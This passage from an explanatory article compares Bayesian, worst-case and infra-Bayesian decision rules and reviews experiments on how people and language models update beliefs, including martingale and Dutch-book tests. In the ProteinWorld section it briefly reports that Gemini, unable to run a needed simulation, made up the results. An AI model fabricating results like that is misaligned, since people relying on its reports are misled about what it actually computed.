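Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, instead set a maximum KL divergence from the model and check whether the best action stays the same for every distribution within it. This is useful when rare events have large stakes. In the lottery example, the closest model gave winning 1,000,000 a probability of one in a million, when the true probability was one in a thousand. If the agent sells these tickets for 2 each, it expects an average profit of 1 per ticket but actually loses an average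 of 998. The KL divergence between the true distribution and the model is less than 0.01 bits, so an agent that guarded against every distribution within 0.01 bits of its model would refuse to sell.

A worst-case rule doesn't help someone deciding whether to buy a ticket, because the buyer's model is already too pessimistic and the worst case among nearby models is even more pessimistic. Such rules protect against losses that the model underestimates, but not against missed opportunities.

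### How large should the set be?

Choosing a credal set, a value of λ or a maximum distance requires judgement, much like choosing a prior. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, point out that the maximin rule doesn't specify the set or how it should change with new information. They derive the set from a Bayesian prior. Each member of the set is a reweighting of the agent's posterior, within limits that reflect how much the agent dislikes ambiguity. As the posterior concentrates on one model, the set shrinks around that model. This is sensible if the model is right, but if it is wrong the agent becomes confident in an error, so Van Oosten and Wang add a separate KL guard for that case.

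*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) instead derives the set of distributions from data, by comparing several training sets whose sources may differ. This gives the size of the set an empirical basis, but the set will still be too small if the next source differs from all the earlier ones.

The experiments by Aryal and colleagues show what is at stake in this choice. Their agent chooses between two arms, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a dangerous world, the better-paying arm also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm pays more often but gives no probability to the world being dangerous. The Bayesian agents start with a probability of either 99% or 1%:

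| Share of worlds that are dangerous | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent clearly outperforms only a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, its caution gives it about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian. The Bayesian also didn't need an accurate prior to avoid disaster. Pulling the dangerous arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding it needlessly adds 0.4, so any Bayesian who gave danger a probability well above 4% would also have avoided the arm.

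Aryal and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about another of their tests, in which one arm's chance of paying is between 0.3 and 0.7, the other's is between 0.4 and 0.8, and both can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, but a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would do the same. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling the second arm even if the first kept paying more, which is sensible if someone is manipulating the arms but otherwise forgoes reward.

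Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over several hypotheses doesn't prepare for every imaginable disaster. Suppose it gives 5% weight to the hypothesis that anything may happen. Every action has the same worst case under that hypothesis, so the hypothesis doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent's caution comes from hypotheses under which some actions are safer than others.

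A weaker form of realizability is still needed because, as Kosoy and Pathak state, the class must contain a true hypothesis, even if that hypothesis describes only part of the world. An agent can always meet this requirement by including "anything may happen", but low regret on that hypothesis is worthless because it guarantees nothing. A true hypothesis is useful only if it is specific enough to guarantee a good reward. The household robot can leave people's behaviour open, but if every useful hypothesis it has about objects is slightly wrong, the regret bounds don't guarantee that it will do well.

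## How people and trained models compare with the ideal

The agents in the theories above follow Bayes' rule, or a variation on it, by definition. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether people and trained networks do the same.

Whether a person or trained model counts as Bayesian depends on what "Bayesian" means. The least demanding requirement is that a learner's probabilities at any one time obey the laws of probability. A learner can meet this requirement and still respond badly to evidence, so many experiments also compare the learner's answers with the correct posterior. The experimenter must know or supply the learner's prior and likelihoods to calculate that posterior.

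The most demanding requirement is that the mind itself combines a prior with likelihoods by Bayes' rule, a question Xue and Rahnev (2026) examine in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*. Correct answers alone can't settle it, because even a well-prepared lookup table could match an ideal Bayesian observer, as Zednik and Jäkel (2014) point out in *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*

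### Chips and medical tests

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards asked people about two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Edwards asked how probable it was that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

Typical answers were between 0.7 and 0.8, but the correct answer is about 0.97. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, and the remaining four red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. A single red chip would justify an answer of 0.7, so people who give that answer after seeing all twelve chips update at a learning rate η of one quarter. Edwards called this tendency *conservatism*.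 It would make sense for someone who suspected the chips were badly mixed, because the draws would then carry less information than twelve independent ones.

In other problems people give the new evidence too much weight. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for it comes out positive in 5% of healthy people. How likely is it that someone with a positive result has the disease? Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and one sick one will test positive, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and nearly half said 95%. Psychologists call this error *base-rate neglect*, because people who make it ignore how rare the disease is.

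People moved too little with the chips and too far with the test, so no single learning rate can describe both results. How an experimenter presents a problem also matters. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum gave people a similar problem about mammograms and told some of them that a harmless cyst can cause a positive result. According to the review *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, this raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 42%. People seem to do better when they can picture how the data arose, but more than half of those told about the cyst still got the problem wrong. In later experiments by other researchers, a causal story sometimes only made the errors smaller.

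### Predictions about films and life spans

People look much more Bayesian when the prior comes from ordinary experience. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict things like a film's total earnings from its earnings so far, or how long a man will live given his current age.

To answer, a Bayesian needs a prior, which is how common each total is in the world, and a likelihood. For the likelihood, Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that one is equally likely to come across the film or the man at any point, so a total of T gives each point a probability proportional to 1/T. Totals smaller than the figure already reached are impossible. The prediction is the median of the posterior, which the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

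The best rule for predicting depends on the shape of the prior:

- Film takings roughly follow a *power law*, in which most films make little and a few make enormous sums. If the prior falls off as 1/T^1.5, the best prediction is 1.59 times the takings so far, whether those are $10 million or $100 million.
- Life spans cluster around an average, so the best prediction for a young man is close to that average and rises only slowly with his age.
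- Terms in the US House of Representatives follow a third kind of distribution, for which the best prediction is the time served so far plus a constant.

The median answers followed these different rules closely. For the reigns of pharaohs, which few people know much about, the answers had the right pattern, but the predicted reigns were too long. The result is impressive because the priors came from records of films, lives and reigns, so the experimenters could not adjust them to fit the answers.

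But the median answer of a large group can be Bayesian even if no individual is. In 2008 Michael Mozer and colleagues showed that the same medians would appear if each person remembered only two examples of each kind and used a simple rule to predict from them. This explanation also fitted the spread of the answers better than the assumption that everyone knew the whole distribution.

### Considering a few hypotheses at a time

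Davis's *Rational representations of uncertainty* describes a similar pattern in many other experiments. A Bayesian who wants to be right as often as possible should always choose the most probable answer. People facing the same question choose different answers, and the share who choose each one tends to match its posterior probability. This makes them right less often. If one answer has a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, always choosing the first is right 70% of the time, while choosing each in proportion to its probability is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

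One explanation is that people draw one or a few hypotheses at random, with probable ones more likely to come up, and act on those instead of weighing them all. Going with the majority of three draws instead of a single draw raises the success rate only from 58% to 61%. If each draw and each action takes a second, drawing once per decision gives 0.29 correct decisions per second, while drawing three times gives only 0.15. A person with many small decisions to make may do best by guessing quickly.

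Sampling could also explain anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Some sampling methods start from an initial value and move away from it in small steps. If each step takes effort, it makes sense to stop early, while the estimate is still close to the initial value.

Bonawitz and colleagues (2014) suggest that children cope with a vast number of possible hypotheses by sampling, which would explain why their answers vary so much. In another paper, Bonawitz and colleagues (2014) describe an algorithm, "win-stay, lose-sample", in which a learner holds one hypothesis at a time. In one version, the learner keeps its hypothesis with the same probability that the hypothesis gave to the latest observation, and otherwise draws a new one from the posterior.

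Suppose 300 people learn about the three coins from the first section this way, and 100 of them start with each coin. The coin lands heads:

| | 0.5 coin | 0.8 coin | 0.2 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People holding this hypothesis before the toss | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People who keep it | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| People who switch to it (or draw it again) | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| People holding it after the toss | 100 | 160 | 40 |
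| Share of the group | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.133 |

The final shares exactly match the Bayesian weights after one heads, although each person commits to a single coin. This saves less effort than it appears to, because the 150 people who drop their hypothesis have to draw from the full posterior, which someone must first compute.

Davis raises two further problems. The first is that for many common kinds of inference, even an approximate answer takes too much computation, so saying that people approximate doesn't explain how they manage it. The second is that a rule of thumb unrelated to Bayes' rule can sometimes do better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same limited resources, so people can use their resources well without approximating Bayes.

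Some data favour simpler mechanisms than Bayesian updating. Benton and colleagues (2024) studied how children revise their judgements about what caused an earlier event. A simple Bayesian model explained the revisions less well than a model of associative learning, in which links between things that occur together grow stronger.

### Can a prior explain anything?

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love object to explaining behaviour from rational principles alone, without studying psychological processes. They compare this approach to behaviourism, which also set mental mechanisms aside. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories", because an analyst can change the prior until the model fits.

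Edwards's chips show how this could happen. Suppose someone sees eight red chips and four blue ones and gives the mostly red bag a probability of 0.7. An analyst who had only this answer could fit a Bayesian model to it perfectly by assuming a prior of 0.07 for that bag. But if the same person sees eight blue chips and four red ones and gives the mostly blue bag a probability of 0.7, the prior for the mostly red bag would have to be 0.93, so no single prior explains both answers. The analyst could still fit both by changing the likelihoods instead, for example by assuming that the person thinks the chips are badly mixed.

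The best defence is to measure the prior separately, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did, or to fit it once and then predict answers to new questions. Defenders of the Bayesian approach also reply that critics misunderstand its aim. They follow the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. On this view, Bayesian models describe the problem and its ideal solution. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) point out that exact inference is intractable in most realistic problems, including recognising objects and diagnosing diseases. A good fit therefore isn't evidence that people calculate the exact solution, but it helps to explain why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another.

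This makes the approach more reasonable but also harder to refute. If people depart from the model, its defender can say that they were solving a slightly different problem. Philosophers have had a similar argument about behaviour that looks thoroughly irrational. Eric Mandelbaum has used behavioural data to argue that human belief updating is the opposite of Bayesian, and Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, replies that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian accounts. Unless such a reply also predicts something new, critics could take it as further evidence that the framework is too flexible.

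Studying mechanisms is a way out of the impasse, and some leading modellers have moved in that direction, as in *Considering psychological mechanisms can change the interpretation of Bayesian models* (Bonawitz and Griffiths, 2026). The 300 coin-watchers illustrate how the interpretation could change. If 53% of a group chooses the 0.8 coin, everyone may be unsure and reporting a random choice, or each person may be committed to one coin. In the second case, people should often repeat their previous answer, so an experimenter could tell the two apart by questioning each person several times.

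Zednik and Jäkel value Bayesian models mainly as a source of such hypotheses. Their example is how people sort objects into categories. After John Anderson proposed a Bayesian account, other psychologists compared his algorithm and two others, borrowed from artificial intelligence for approximate inference, with experimental data. The most plausible was a *particle filter*, which keeps a limited number of sampled hypotheses and revises them as data arrive.

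Xue and Rahnev propose a direct test of whether people use Bayes' rule. Participants judge which way a faint striped pattern tilts. The experimenter varies how common each tilt is, what a correct answer earns and how faint the pattern is. Four settings for each give 64 conditions, enough to distinguish a model that applies Bayes' rule from one that only checks whether the signal is stronger than some threshold. Researchers have already compared similar models of people's confidence in what they see, and the evidence so far favours models that base confidence on the strength of the signal, without Bayes' rule.

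### Why training on prediction favours the mixture

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, usually with log loss as the penalty. When the training data come from many different sources, this pushes the network towards the Bayesian mixture's predictions, even though nobody programs it to use Bayes' rule.

Suppose the training data are 3,000 records of coin tosses, 1,000 from each of the three coins. On average, 285 of the records begin with heads, heads, tails: 125 from the fair coin, 128 from the 0.8 coin and 32 from the 0.2 coin. About 171 of those 285 continue with heads. The network therefore minimises its loss after this opening by giving heads a probability of 171/285, or 0.60, which is also the forecast of a Bayesian who starts with equal weights on the three coins. The network doesn't need a list of the coins or labels showing which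 coin produced each record.

The same argument applies to any collection of sources. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture in which each source's prior weight is its share of the training data. Any other predictor's extra loss is its KL divergence from that mixture.

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and co-authors used this idea to explain *in-context learning*. A language model that reads a few film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", can often label the next one correctly, although its weights don't change. They proposed that the prompt acts as evidence about the hidden concept behind the text, such as the task or type of document, and that the model predicts as if it had done a Bayesian update on that evidence. They supported the proposal with proofs and with experiments on artificial text from a mixture of simple random sources.

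Training only pushes a network toward the ideal. A finite network may not reach it, the argument covers only text like the training data, and developers usually train a model further to turn it into a chatbot. Networks that researchers train specifically for Bayesian inference can come very close. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) cites a network whose posteriors for some standard statistical models are almost as good as those of the best sampling methods.

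General language models show the influence of something like a prior. Psychologists gave GPT-4 the questions about films and life spans, and its answers implied priors close to the true distributions. But GPT-4 also seemed to rely on what is common in text even when it could get the answer by counting. It counted letters correctly more often when there were 30 than when there were 29, and 30 appears in ordinary text more than four times as often as 29.

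### A test that needs no prior

Comparing a language model with the correct posterior normally requires knowing the model's prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) avoids this problem by using a test that any Bayesian who considers the order of the observations irrelevant must pass, whatever their prior.

The test relies on the fact that a Bayesian's forecast doesn't change, on average, when it updates on data simulated from that forecast. After heads, heads, tails, the agent in the three-coin example gives heads a probability of 0.60. If it simulates the next toss from this forecast, a simulated heads would raise the forecast to 0.67, and a simulated tails would lower it to 0.50. Heads comes up in 60% of the simulations, so the average new forecast is (0.60 × 0.67) + (0.40 × 0.50), or 0.60, the same as before. A sequence whose expected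 future value always equals its present value is a *martingale*. If a model's average forecast drifts as it reads its own simulated data, the model is not updating as a Bayesian would.

Falck and colleagues showed language models 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time and had them continue the sequence. They compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior. Most of the models stayed within the expected range over 25 simulated tosses, though GPT-4 often didn't. Models fell outside it more often over 100 tosses. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test written in words, which listed 80 patients and whether each had a symptom and a disease.

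A second check measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks. A Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin's bias roughly halves when the number of tosses quadruples. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given few tosses.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Long simulations are a severe test, though, because a model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the short simulations. They also suggest that the training that turns a model into an assistant may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the older GPT-3. Passing the test doesn't confirm that a model is Bayesian, either, since a forecaster that always gives heads a probability of one half will pass without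 learning anything.

### Tests of 2025 and 2026

Later tests had more favourable results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran and colleagues, 2025) compared how much models changed their probabilities with the change Bayes' rule requires. In five families of models without assistant training, larger and more capable models followed the rule more closely.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The model's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then stabilised. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks trained on data simulated from a chosen prior. Those networks became slightly too certain over the first few steps and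 then held steady.

A stable belief can still be inaccurate. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 78% of the questions right when it answered once, but 50% when Kim and colleagues averaged a long run of its repeated answers. Accuracy returned to 78% when the run started with five independently drawn answers. Further training to reduce drift in their answers made the models more consistent but didn't always make their probabilities more accurate.

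*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the idea to models that reason about a question before settling on a probability. It treats a model as departing from Bayesian reasoning if the model's starting opinion predicts which way it will change its mind. The result is harder to interpret here because the evidence comes from outside the model. A perfect Bayesian with a uniform prior who watches a coin that lands heads 80% of the time will predictably move from 0.5 towards 0.8. A bad score can therefore result from a poor prior as well as from poor updating.

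*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. It first tests whether a model's probabilities for related future events allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When the questions were put to a model in separate conversations, a Dutch book was possible in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in only three of the 30 cases, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, in one. A model can keep its answers consistent when the earlier ones are in its context, but its answers in separate conversations don't appear to come from one fixed set of probabilities.

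They then tested the model's updating in two games. The first was Twenty Questions about animals. No outside standard exists for how probable a "yes" is for each animal, so they calculated what the model's posterior should be from its own likelihoods. In the second, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify one of eight invented kinds of protein from up to six experiments. They gave it the prior and every relevant probability, so they could compare its answer with the correct posterior.

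All five models did badly at both games when they had to answer without reasoning first. On average, their final probability for the right answer was more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. Three of the models could also reason at length before answering, which helped a great deal. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were almost exact, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

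In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihoods could not be calculated with a formula. Gemini identified that a simulation was needed, but it could not run one and made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

In ProteinWorld, then, these models could apply Bayes' rule when the question gave them the prior and likelihoods. The implicit inference that Xie and co-authors described is a different ability, because it would have to work without written reasoning, and the models failed without such reasoning. Twenty Questions is closer to ordinary learning, because the model used its own likelihoods, and there the agreement was weaker.

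*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) gave people and language models the same task and measured how each departed from ideal Bayesian inference. Longer reasoning improved how the models drew conclusions from evidence much more than how they chose which evidence to gather. It also made their strategies more like people's.

### World models in capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that someone could recover the model from the agent's choices.

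The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, where the agent sees the current state and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An observer can recover a probability from an agent's choices by giving it either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever lights a lamp 30% of the time, and that the agent knows how to act but nobody can see inside it. Its goal is to pull the lever 100 times and light the lamp either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action must show which it is attempting. A capable agent will attempt "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It will switch at around k = 30, so the observer can infer that the probability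 is about 0.3.

If P is the true probability of some result of an action, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the lever, with n = 101 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.06. If an agent achieves only half of the best possible success rate but can pursue goals of about 1,000 steps, its behavior still reveals the probability to within 0.03. But for a result with a probability of one in a thousand and n = 101, the bound is more than four times the probability itself, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about such rare events. These events can matter a great deal when the stakes are large, as with the lottery ticket.

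The result also fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed next, so its choices can reveal that one lever is better than another without revealing how often either one works.

The theorem shows that one can recover a single set of probabilities for a single environment from a competent agent. This doesn't prove that capable agents are Bayesian, because a Bayesian gives a weight to each of many candidate worlds. The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent became competent. Evolution or a programmer could have fixed its behaviour in advance. If the lamp began to light 60% of the time, such an agent might go on acting as if the figure were 30%. The theorem would then no longer apply, because the agent would no longer be competent.

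Finding evidence that an agent has a prior and updates it would require putting the agent in an unfamiliar environment, tracking its expectations as it gains experience, and comparing the changes with Bayes' rule. In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues did something like this with small networks with memory. They trained the networks on many randomly drawn prediction and gambling tasks, so a network had to infer which task it was facing each time. They could reconstruct an ideal Bayesian's posterior from the networks' internal states.
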